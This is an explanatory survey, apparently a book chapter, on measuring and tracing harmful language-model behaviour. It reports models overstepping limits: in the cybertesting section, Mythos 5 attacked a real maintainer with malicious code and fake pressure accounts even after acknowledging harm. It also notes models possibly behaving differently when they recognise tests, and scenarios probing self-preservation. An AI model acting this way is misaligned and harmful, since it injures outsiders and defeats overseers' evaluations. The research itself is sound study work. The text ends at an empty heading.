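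The OpenAI results also suggest that misalignment can be detected early. The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in a version trained on honest code, even though both scored 0% on the main misalignment test. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good training data, the feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data. The model began to give misaligned answers only when the share was much higher, around 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

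## Separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model

The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code looked more than three times as misaligned on one set of questions as on another. The rate of harmful output depends on both the model and the prompts, so researchers have to vary both to measure each one's effect.

### What a prompt can contribute

The harmful content may already be in the prompt. If a user pastes in a racist pamphlet and asks for a translation, the racism in the output comes from the pamphlet. If the user instead asks how to make a poison, the model has to supply the facts itself. A prompt can also assign the model a role, such as a villain, and the villainous lines it then writes are weak evidence about how it behaves as an assistant. If the prompt is neutral but the output is harmful, the model probably already had a harmful tendency.

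A single transcript can't show whether a harmful output came from the prompt or the model. Suppose a chatbot threatens a user who asked for help with a spreadsheet. An unseen system prompt may have told it to talk like a gangster, or it may have copied threats from the spreadsheet. The transcript also doesn't show whether the chatbot would threaten one user in ten or one in a hundred thousand. To find out, an investigator would have to rerun the conversation many times, remove the system prompt, swap the spreadsheet and try other models. Even tiny changes to the prompt can matter. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, misbehaved less in a scenario that called the AI Claude.

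Researchers can also mislead themselves by searching for prompts that produce misbehaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of this mistake, called circular analysis. Suppose a scenario includes a threat to shut down the model, and a researcher keeps adjusting the scenario until the model misbehaves. The researcher then removes the threat, and the misbehaviour stops. This looks like evidence of self-preservation, but almost any change might have had the same effect, because the researcher had tuned the scenario until it only just produced misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their own tests too, because the first versions typically produced no misbehaviour. To limit the problem, they tried each adjustment on randomly chosen models and versions of the scenario, not just on the most provocative version.

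### Prompted and unprompted toxicity

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to separate what models write unprompted from what they write in response to prompts. They first had five language models write with no prompt except the marker that starts a text. Perspective API, an automated rater, scored each output's toxicity from 0 to 1. All five models could be expected to produce at least one output above 0.5 within 100 attempts. CTRL, which can imitate different kinds of text, was clearly less toxic than the others when set to write like Wikipedia.

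The researchers then took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had the models continue the first half. The Wikipedia setting lost most of its advantage. It produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 44% of non-toxic prompts, compared with 48% for GPT-2.

These rates sound alarming partly because they count the worst of 25 attempts. When Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-2 continue non-toxic prompts only once each, about 4.2% of the continuations were toxic. If every prompt carried the same 4.2% risk, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be

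1 − (1 − 0.042)²⁵ ≈ 0.66

The actual figure was 0.48. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of prompts, and *TriEval* (2026) warns that Perspective API can change between versions. But we would expect a lower figure if some prompts are much riskier than others, because a prompt that yields ten toxic continuations counts only once. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five models wrote something highly toxic at least once. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, and the innocent-looking ones often ended in an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of".

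They also trained two copies of GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, one on toxic documents and the other on non-toxic ones. The table shows how often each copy wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts.

| Prompt | After non-toxic text | Original GPT-2 | After toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 33% | 93% |
| Non-toxic | 23% | 48% | 77% |
| Toxic | 59% | 88% | 96% |

The training text had the largest effect when there was no prompt, with a gap of 84 points between the two copies. The gap was 54 points with non-toxic prompts and 37 with toxic ones. It was smallest with toxic prompts partly because they already brought the original model to 88%, which left little room for an increase.

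More recent open models seem to follow the prompt more closely. According to *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 produced toxic text for over 98% of toxic prompts but generally did not for non-toxic prompts.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, combined about 1,200 toxic prompts from the 2020 collection with different system prompts. They compared ordinary assistants with reasoning models made from assistants of that kind. With a neutral system prompt, the assistants had an average toxicity of 17.7%, and reasoning models made by supervised fine-tuning had 41.9%. A system prompt that prohibited toxic language lowered the assistants' figure to 13.5%, a reduction of about a quarter, but it lowered the fine-tuned models' figure only to 40.9%. Reasoning models made by reinforcement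 learning responded to the same instruction better than the original assistants did, with a drop from 31.4% to 20.9%. (Each figure is an average over several models, so part of the difference may depend on which models were in each group.)

The effect of an instruction therefore depends on how the model was trained. Testing several prompts on one model, or several models on one prompt, would not have revealed this.

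### The full experiment

To cover the main sources of harm, a factorial experiment would vary whether the model's pretraining data was filtered, whether it had safety training, and whether it refuses, giving eight models. Safety training and refusal are separate factors because other effects of safety training can remain after the model stops refusing. To produce a model that refuses but has no other safety training, the researcher could fine-tune it only on a small set of refusals.

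The researcher would then give all eight models the same prompts. Some would be direct requests for harmful content, and others would be neutral, such as office tasks and open questions about the model's opinions. Each prompt would appear in several paraphrases to test whether the results depend on the wording. Multiple-choice questions would appear with the options in different orders, as in the eight prompt formats of *Alignment Pretraining*. The researcher would also run every prompt with an empty system prompt, after checking that the chat template doesn't insert a default one.

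Each prompt needs several samples because a model can answer it differently each time. Each model also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Even a thousand samples from one trained model can't replace a second training run, because they all share the random effects of the first.

The choice of prompts is also a matter of chance. Researchers who write 20 prompts usually want to know about the thousands of similar ones they could have written. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, compare careless handling of such choices to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers treat a sample of test items as if no others existed. The remedy is to treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population and state what that population is.

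### A worked example

Suppose a researcher sends direct requests for dangerous instructions to four models, all with the same safety training. These invented figures are the percentages of outputs that contain usable harmful content:

| Pretraining data | Refusal intact | Refusal lost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2% | 60% | 58 points |
| Filtered | 1% | 8% | 7 points |

How much of the harm comes from the loss of refusal? It adds 58 points in one row and 7 in the other. The difference between these is the interaction:

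(60 − 2) − (8 − 1) = 51 points

The worst model produces 59 points more harm than the safest one. Starting from the safest model, removing refusal adds 7 points and then switching to unfiltered data adds 52, so the loss of refusal seems to account for 12% of the increase. In the opposite order, unfiltered data adds 1 point and the loss of refusal adds 58, or 98%. Both calculations are correct, so neither change has a fixed share of the increase.

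Now suppose the researcher gives the same four models neutral prompts and counts threats, insults and other harmful text that nobody requested. This test works only if the filter removed hostile text as well as dangerous facts.

| Pretraining data | Refusal intact | Refusal lost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| Filtered | 1% | 2% | 1 point |

Here unfiltered data adds 3 points whether or not the model refuses, so the interaction is zero. The loss of refusal adds only 1 point, which is plausible because an innocent prompt contains nothing to refuse. Pretraining data now matters more than refusal, although the models are the same.

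An average over both kinds of prompt depends on the mixture. If half the prompts are direct requests, losing refusal raises the average by 29.5 points for the model with unfiltered data. If only 1% are, it raises the average by about 1.6. A safety benchmark may resemble the first mixture and everyday use the second, so a researcher should report the two kinds of prompt separately before averaging them.

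### The regression

With more factors, a researcher would fit a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't. Let P be the probability that an output is harmful:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁U + b₂L + b₃UL + b₄S + uₚ + vₛ + wₚₘ

The left side is the log odds. U is 1 for unfiltered pretraining data and 0 for filtered, L is 1 if the model has lost refusal and 0 if it hasn't, and S is 1 if the model had safety training.

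- b₀ is the log odds of harm when U, L and S are all 0.
- b₁, b₂ and b₄ are the effects of unfiltered data, lost refusal and safety training, each when the others are absent.
- b₃ is the interaction, the extra effect of having unfiltered data and lost refusal together.
- uₚ is how much more or less harm prompt p causes than the average prompt.
- vₛ is the same for training run s.
- wₚₘ covers prompts that work unusually well or badly on a particular model m.

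The last three terms are random effects. The researcher assumes that each comes from a distribution centred on zero and estimates its width. Sampling randomness needs no separate term because P already describes it. A fuller version would include the interactions of S with the other factors and separate effects for neutral prompts.

Without S and the random effects, the coefficients for the direct requests in the example are b₀ = −4.60, b₁ = 0.70, b₂ = 2.15 and b₃ = 2.14. Losing refusal multiplies the odds of harm by about 8.6 in the model trained on filtered data and by about 73.5 in the one trained on unfiltered data. The interaction therefore remains on the odds scale, which is worth checking because an interaction in percentage points can disappear on another scale.

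Järviniemi and colleagues used a regression of this kind in *Propensity Inference*. They varied 12 features of the prompt and its setting independently, such as whether the AI had been given a goal and whether it faced replacement, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 test environments. They prefer odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are 4 points. (Someone who wants to know how many people will receive a harmful answer still needs the points.)

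Giving the AI a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with those of the people around it, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases with a clear effect. Instructions against misbehaving also had large effects. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything for the AI mattered little. This is some evidence that these models were responding more to the story in the prompt than to the likely consequences of their actions. However, the researchers caution that they made the consequences less obvious in the text than the conflicts.

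### How much prompts, models and chance contribute

A variance decomposition starts from the same idea but asks how much of the total variation comes from each source. Haase and colleagues gave 12 models 10 versions of a prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle, with 100 samples for each combination. They modelled the score of each response as

Yₘₚᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₚ + (αβ)ₘₚ + εₘₚᵣ

Here μ is the overall average, and αₘ and βₚ are how far the averages for model m and prompt p differ from it. The term (αβ)ₘₚ is the remaining difference that arises when a prompt affects some models more than others, and εₘₚᵣ is the chance variation in run r. The variances of the last four terms add up to the total variance.

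| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt together | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance between runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompts' share fell from 36% to 4% between the two measures, even though the models and prompts were the same. The shares also depend on which prompts and models the researchers included. If the ten prompts had been more extreme, their share would have been larger, and if the 12 models had been more similar, their share would have been smaller. The method can be used to study harmful outputs, but these percentages don't apply to them because the prompts were about bottles.

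The variances also show where to spend effort. For one model design, the uncertainty in an average rate of harm is roughly

standard error = √(σ²ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ / P + σ²ₛₑₑd / S + σ²ₛₐₘₚₗₑ / N)

where P is now the number of prompts, S the number of training runs and N the total number of outputs. Suppose the true average is 60%, and rates typically differ by 20 points between prompts and by 4 points between training runs. The sampling variance is then about 2,000 in squared percentage points.

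With 10 prompts, one training run and 100 samples per prompt, the standard error is √(40 + 16 + 2) ≈ 7.6 points. A researcher who considered only the 1,000 samples would report √2 ≈ 1.4 points. With 50 prompts, three training runs and five samples of each combination, the standard error is √(8 + 5.3 + 2.7) = 4 points, from only 750 outputs. More prompts and training runs reduce the uncertainty much more than extra samples do. (Comparing two models on the same prompts cancels some of the variation between prompts, but not the variation between training runs.)

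### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software update it described as "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

The update went live late on July 7 and lasted 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that it accidentally added outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Dataconomy quotes two of these instructions, which told Grok to "tell it like it is" and to "reflect the tone and context of the post". According to The Decoder, the second led Grok to mirror even extremist posts.

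xAI's explanation is plausible as far as the instructions go. If Grok wrote such posts with the instructions and not without them, then the instructions were a source. But that comparison can't show that the model played no part. For that, xAI would have to give the same instructions and the same posts to other models. If those models declined to praise Hitler, then something about Grok was a source too, and the instructions and the model would interact just as refusal and pretraining data do in the worked example.

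The posts that Grok was answering are another possible source of the harmful replies. An instruction to mirror the tone of a post should cause much more harm when the post is extremist. A full test would try each instruction with both extremist and ordinary posts, on several models. Antisemitic replies to ordinary posts would suggest that the model was the source, because those posts contain no antisemitism to copy.

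The prompt also changed more than once that week. Before xAI gave its explanation, Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. She concluded that Grok's training and the material it collects had probably contributed to the posts. xAI later removed the old code and restructured the whole system, so the fact that the posts stopped can't show which change stopped them.

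Musk partly contradicted his company. On July 12, in a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". His statement isn't a controlled test either, and he was promising a better model in the same post. Still, it suggests that the people running Grok didn't think the prompt was the whole problem. The public evidence supports xAI's claim that the instructions triggered the posts, but not its claim that the cause was independent of the model.

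### Replays of a cybertesting incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the kind of test that is missing for Grok. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

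The setup could explain some of this. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers had not told the models to avoid the internet, and that AISI wasn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. According to Cyber Daily, a configuration mistake also left the exercise with no apparent solution, which AISI thought had pushed the models toward more extreme methods. Mythos 5 had described its target as a simulated person. Perhaps a clearer prompt would have stopped it.

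Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with replays in which another model simulated the internet. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification.

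Given about four clarifications and asked directly, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking, and did so in all 25 replays even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", after which it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The prompt therefore had a large effect, but only when it contained an explicit prohibition. Facts that should have stopped the attack did not, which counts against the simplest excuse for the model, that it attacked only because nobody had told it the target was real. The rate under the prohibition is uncertain because there were only 25 replays (a standard 95% interval is about 3% to 31%).

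The replays have other limits. The researchers edited the model's own summary rather than the system prompt or the user's message, where people would normally put such a rule and where it might have more effect. The summary also still contained the model's plan for the attack, so the replays tested whether Mythos 5 would stop something it had already begun. All of the replays started from a single incident.

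To test whether the behaviour was more general, the researchers created 100 other simulated exercises and gave them to eight models. The results below show the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason given in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
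| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight models faced the same exercises, so the range from 0% to 60% must come largely from differences between the models. But the rates are an imperfect ranking of the models' dispositions. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so an easier target might have raised its rate. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet.

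Newer Claude models often mentioned that they might be in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore have lower rates because they behave better or because they are better at recognising a test. A model that recognises a test is in effect responding to a different prompt from one that doesn't.

Part of the apparent inconsistency between the models' answers and actions came from the wording of the follow-up question. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch.

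Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that made finishing seem acceptable. This is consistent with the model's mistaken arguments, which all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. But the experiments can't confirm it because they varied the prompts and the models, not the training. Confirming it would require training a second Mythos 5 with different rewards.

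### Errors by automated judges

Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of outputs, so they use another model as a judge, and its mistakes become part of the result. Suppose a judge catches a share s of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If the true rate of harm is h, the judge will report

observed rate = s·h + f·(1 − h)

Suppose s, the share of harmful outputs that are flagged, is 0.90, and f, the share of harmless outputs that are flagged, is 0.05. A true rate of 60% is then measured as 56%, which is close. But a true rate of 2% is measured as 6.7%, and most of the flagged outputs are harmless. Differences between models are multiplied by s − f, or 0.85, so the 51-point interaction in the worked example would appear as about 43 points.

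The judge's errors distort the comparison more when their rate differs between models. A model without refusal may also leave out the usual warnings, and a judge may mistake the lack of warnings for harm. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 20% of harmless outputs from models that have lost refusal but still 5% of those from other models. For the models trained on filtered data, losing refusal would then seem to add about 20 points instead of 7.

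In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge the safety of 141 responses, using five wordings of the instructions, three randomness settings and eight repetitions. The judges rated 94% of responses safe, mostly unanimously. But their disagreements about particular responses accounted for 44% of the total variation, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 5%. In many of the disputed cases, the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. Using one judge instead of three would have roughly doubled the variance of the final estimate.

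Other studies find that the choice of judge strongly affects scores. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge explained about seven times as much variation in scores as the way researchers prompted it, and a prompt that helped one judge didn't necessarily help another. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in a benchmark to differences between judges when researchers use a single judge and a single response. Asking the same judge again doesn't help much, because repetition with fixed instructions measures only the judge's random variation and can't reveal an error that it makes every time (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, 2026).

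In the AISI replays, Opus 5 classified the results, including its own. When the researchers used summaries of the models' reasoning instead of the full text, refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. The researchers think these refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries. An evaluator who saw only the summaries might have credited Mythos 5 with refusals it never made.

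The opposite mistake is to count everything except a refusal as harmful. A model that doesn't refuse may give useless or wrong instructions, ask what the user means, or answer only the harmless part of the question. *Propensity Inference* counted recent Claude models as misbehaving in one environment when they didn't send an email the user had asked for. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification first, which may have been sensible.

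This mistake can hide the effect that a factorial experiment is meant to find. In the worked example, filtering cut the rate of usable harmful content from 60% to 8%. Suppose, though, that both models without refusal answer 95% of the direct requests, and both models with refusal answer 4%. An evaluator who counts answers would find that losing refusal adds 91 points whatever the pretraining data, and would wrongly conclude that filtering did nothing. To catch such errors, people need to check a random sample of outputs from every combination of model and prompt type, because a judge that is accurate for one combination may be wrong about another.

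## Tracing a harmful behaviour to training examples

A factorial experiment can show that preference data made a model more harmful, but not which of several hundred thousand preference pairs were responsible. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. A developer who knows which examples contributed most can delete them, correct them or look into where they came from.

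### Retraining without one example

The ideal way to measure one example's effect on a behaviour is to train a model on the whole dataset, train another from the same starting point without that example, and compare how the two behave. Doing this for n examples takes n + 1 training runs, so a dataset of 378,000 pairs would need 378,001. Most of the measured differences would be noise, because removing one pair in 378,000 usually changes the behaviour much less than changing the random seed does.

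Leaving out one example at a time can mislead even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a document that teaches a model to threaten people, and one copy is enough. Deleting either copy changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, avoid this by averaging an example's effect over many subsets of the data, so the two copies would share the credit. But they need even more training runs, and Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, say such methods take too much computation to be practical even for small models.

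In practice, researchers estimate a score for every example without retraining, remove the highest-scoring examples together, and then retrain once or a few times to test whether the estimates were accurate.

### Influence functions

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise L, the average loss over all examples. If one example z now gets a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves slightly, and calculus gives the approximate shift in the parameters:

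shift ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Let φ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log probability of a set of harmful answers. Multiplying the shift by the slope of φ gives the change in behaviour, and dividing by ε gives the influence of the example:

influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

- ℓ(z) is the model's loss on example z, and ∇ℓ(z) is its gradient, a list of how much the loss would change with each parameter.
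- ∇φ is the same kind of list for the behaviour. The ᵀ means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply L curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the shift in directions where L curves steeply, because the other examples hold the parameters in place there.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

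An invented model has a single parameter, with ∇φ = 2, ∇ℓ(z) = −3 and H = 6. The influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, each has a weight of 1/10,000, so removing z should lower φ by about 0.0001.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change in the data is small. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, and removing a tenth of the data isn't a small change. The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

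Many methods leave out the Hessian and only compare gradients. An example gets a high score if training on it pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on a harmful answer would. Short answers tend to have larger gradients (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Where Did It Go Wrong?*), so multiplying gradients directly can favour short examples. Cosine similarity reduces this problem by comparing only the gradients' directions.

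Comparing gradients now takes little compute. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. They used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, calculated gradients for its last four blocks of layers and stored them in compressed form.

### Comparing activations and searching for words

Other methods look at the model's activations instead of its gradients. The researcher first finds a direction v for the behaviour, for instance by subtracting the average activation for harmless answers from the average for harmful ones. Each training example then gets the score

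score = v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer))

where a is the average activation as the model reads the prompt with that answer. A high score means that the training answer lies further in the harmful direction than what the model would have written by itself, so training on it should pull the model that way. A faster version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer.

Kowal and colleagues show that these scores can be derived by simplifying the influence formula in several ways, including treating the loss as equally curved in every direction. Their own method, Concept Influence, keeps the gradients and the Hessian but measures an example's influence on the direction v instead of on one answer. They wanted to avoid matches on irrelevant details. For example, a harmful answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy, and ordinary influence functions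 linked it to training data about legal terms and tax relief.

They timed the methods on 1,000 examples:

| Method | Uses gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | No | 57 seconds |
| Activation difference, as in the formula above | No | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | Yes | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Yes | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the last two don't include estimating the Hessian. The faster methods assume that one direction captures the behaviour, and they don't model how training would change the parameters.

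A researcher can also search the training data for passages that share wording with the harmful output. An index makes this fast even over a huge corpus, but outsiders can do it only if the developer has published the corpus. The search can find a source only if its wording resembles the output's. This is often true of facts, and Kowal and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which simple word matching rivalled influence methods at tracing them. The search works badly for dispositions. For example, training on insecure code made GPT-4o advocate enslaving humans, although the code contained nothing on that subject.

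### How OLMo 2 learned to comply

The best-documented case from real training data is OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The Allen Institute for AI published versions of the model from before and after DPO, along with the preference data. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri report that DPO taught the 7-billion-parameter model to comply with some harmful requests that it had refused before. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.)

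The new behaviour appeared only when the request came with a certain kind of harmless addition; without it, both versions refused. For one request with the addition, the earlier version complied in none of 100 attempts and the later one in 95. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so it is a more realistic test than most.

To find the direction for the behaviour, the researchers had another model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 for which only the later version complied, and only when the addition was present. They ran the earlier version on the refusal and the compliant answer to each request, subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer, and averaged the differences. They confirmed that this direction controlled the behaviour in the earlier version.

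They subtracted the rejected response from the accepted one in the same way for every preference pair, then ranked all 378,000 pairs by how closely the result matched the direction. In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the user had asked for crude or sexual humour or for mockery of a public figure. The accepted response complied and the rejected one refused, so the data directly rewarded the model for complying.

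The researchers then changed the data, repeated DPO and tested the new models on 120 requests from real conversations, with 100 responses to each.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four models | 84% |

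The 30,000 pairs were 8% of the data. Removing them didn't noticeably affect the model's performance at mathematics or instruction-following, though it refused harmless requests slightly more often. Swapping the responses made the model slightly worse at mathematics.

The 84% in the last row may partly reflect a much larger cut to the data. Twenty language models had written the responses, and the researchers picked the four with the highest share of their own accepted responses in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. If all 20 had contributed equally, removing every pair that involved any of the four would delete about 37% of the data. Different ranking methods also led to different sets of four.

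The researchers compared their activation ranking with one based on gradients and one in which GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of each response. Both alternatives did better when they removed only a small number of pairs, but the activation ranking did best when they removed 30,000. Running it on the whole dataset cost about $30, not counting the work of finding the direction, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

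A preference dataset rewarded compliance with harmful requests, possibly because its grader, GPT-4o, gave too much credit for following instructions. The response GPT-4o graded highest became the accepted one. Some of the lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite fault. In one, the accepted response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The dataset therefore contained contradictory examples of when to refuse, and in this situation the examples that rewarded compliance had the stronger effect.

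Because Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model, they have good evidence that these pairs were a source of the compliance. But the pairs may not be the source of what the model then wrote, since it had probably learned how to insult people or spread rumours long before. The method worked only because the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for.

### Predicting effects before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) later tried to remove that limitation by predicting what a preference dataset would teach a model before training. They ran a model on the accepted and rejected responses and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features. If a feature is consistently more active in accepted responses, DPO should strengthen it.

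They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci, Olmo 3's preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs. Across groups of related features, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group changed during DPO. For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, they accounted for 58%. These prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, so there was less to learn from. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so the predictions might be worse for prompts unlike the training data.

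Dolci weakened refusal, as predicted, which is consistent with the rise in unsafe answers that Latif and colleagues found after the DPO stage of Olmo 3. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's shorter public account of the work, reports that many of the responsible pairs used a fictional setting to justify a harmful request. The method also found behaviours that people would be unlikely to test for. For example, one group of pairs rewarded the model for writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

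Finding a problem was easier than fixing it. The most reliable fix for weakened refusal was to change the reward during training:

new reward = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly the response shows the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the penalty fairly consistently increased refusal of harmful requests without increasing refusal of harmless ones. But it produced a statistically significant reduction in only one of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, inventing web links on sensitive topics. The other three included flattery in response to nonsense about physics.

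The model kept writing questionable fan fiction even after the researchers deleted the examples they could find. They then found a much larger set of similar ones in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before DPO. The model had apparently learned the behaviour at that stage, and other preference pairs may have been enough to strengthen it.

Goodfire sells software based on this method, so tests by other groups would be valuable. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) notes that the work depended on published preference pairs, intermediate versions of the model and reproducible training recipes. Other groups would need the same kind of access, but few developers release all of these.

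### Planted examples and real datasets

Attribution methods look most accurate when researchers have planted the harmful examples. Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones, fine-tuned three models on the mixture and tried to identify the examples responsible for the models' harmful answers. Their method combines the activation at the end of the prompt with a gradient at the start of the answer. Of the 250 examples it ranked highest, 97% to 99% were planted. The share was 10% to 23% with standard influence functions and would be 5% with random selection.

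The score is impressive, but the task is easy because openly harmful examples stand out among ordinary instructions. A person reading the dataset could find most of them too. The score also measures how many planted examples a method finds, not how much harm removing them prevents.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that was half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as bad medical advice, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. This made the models less malicious in every case, and Concept Influence worked best. The vector filter sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were flawed answers to school mathematics problems, which look nothing like malice.

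Another test used a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Training on all of it raised a base model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the safest 5%, as ranked by the vector filter, produced a model that scored 0.8 and followed instructions equally well. This is encouraging, but there was very little malice to remove.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tested data filtering first on a planted behaviour and then on ordinary ones. For the planted test, they trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then used several methods to choose half the data to remove, and retrained on the rest.

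| How they chose the examples to remove | Misaligned answers | Share of the risky examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.9% | 50% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 12.2% | 71% |
| Activation shift | 6.1% | 68% |
| Probe | 2.7% | 76% |
| A language model reading each example | 0.0% | 97% |

Influence functions removed slightly more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. Perhaps the activation method found the examples that contributed more to the misalignment.

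Rosser and Lee then used the same methods on a small version of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, with about 25,000 examples. They picked seven behaviours that the model showed more after fine-tuning than before, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores, and in a second round the top 25%.

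For most behaviours, removing the training examples that the methods had linked to the behaviour worked no better than removing the same number at random. An apparent success with references to ethical frameworks came from a training run that had barely turned the model into an assistant. Refusal was the one clear exception. The model refused less when the examples linked to refusal were removed, and adding such examples to a model trained only on code brought refusal back.

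### Why removing examples can fail

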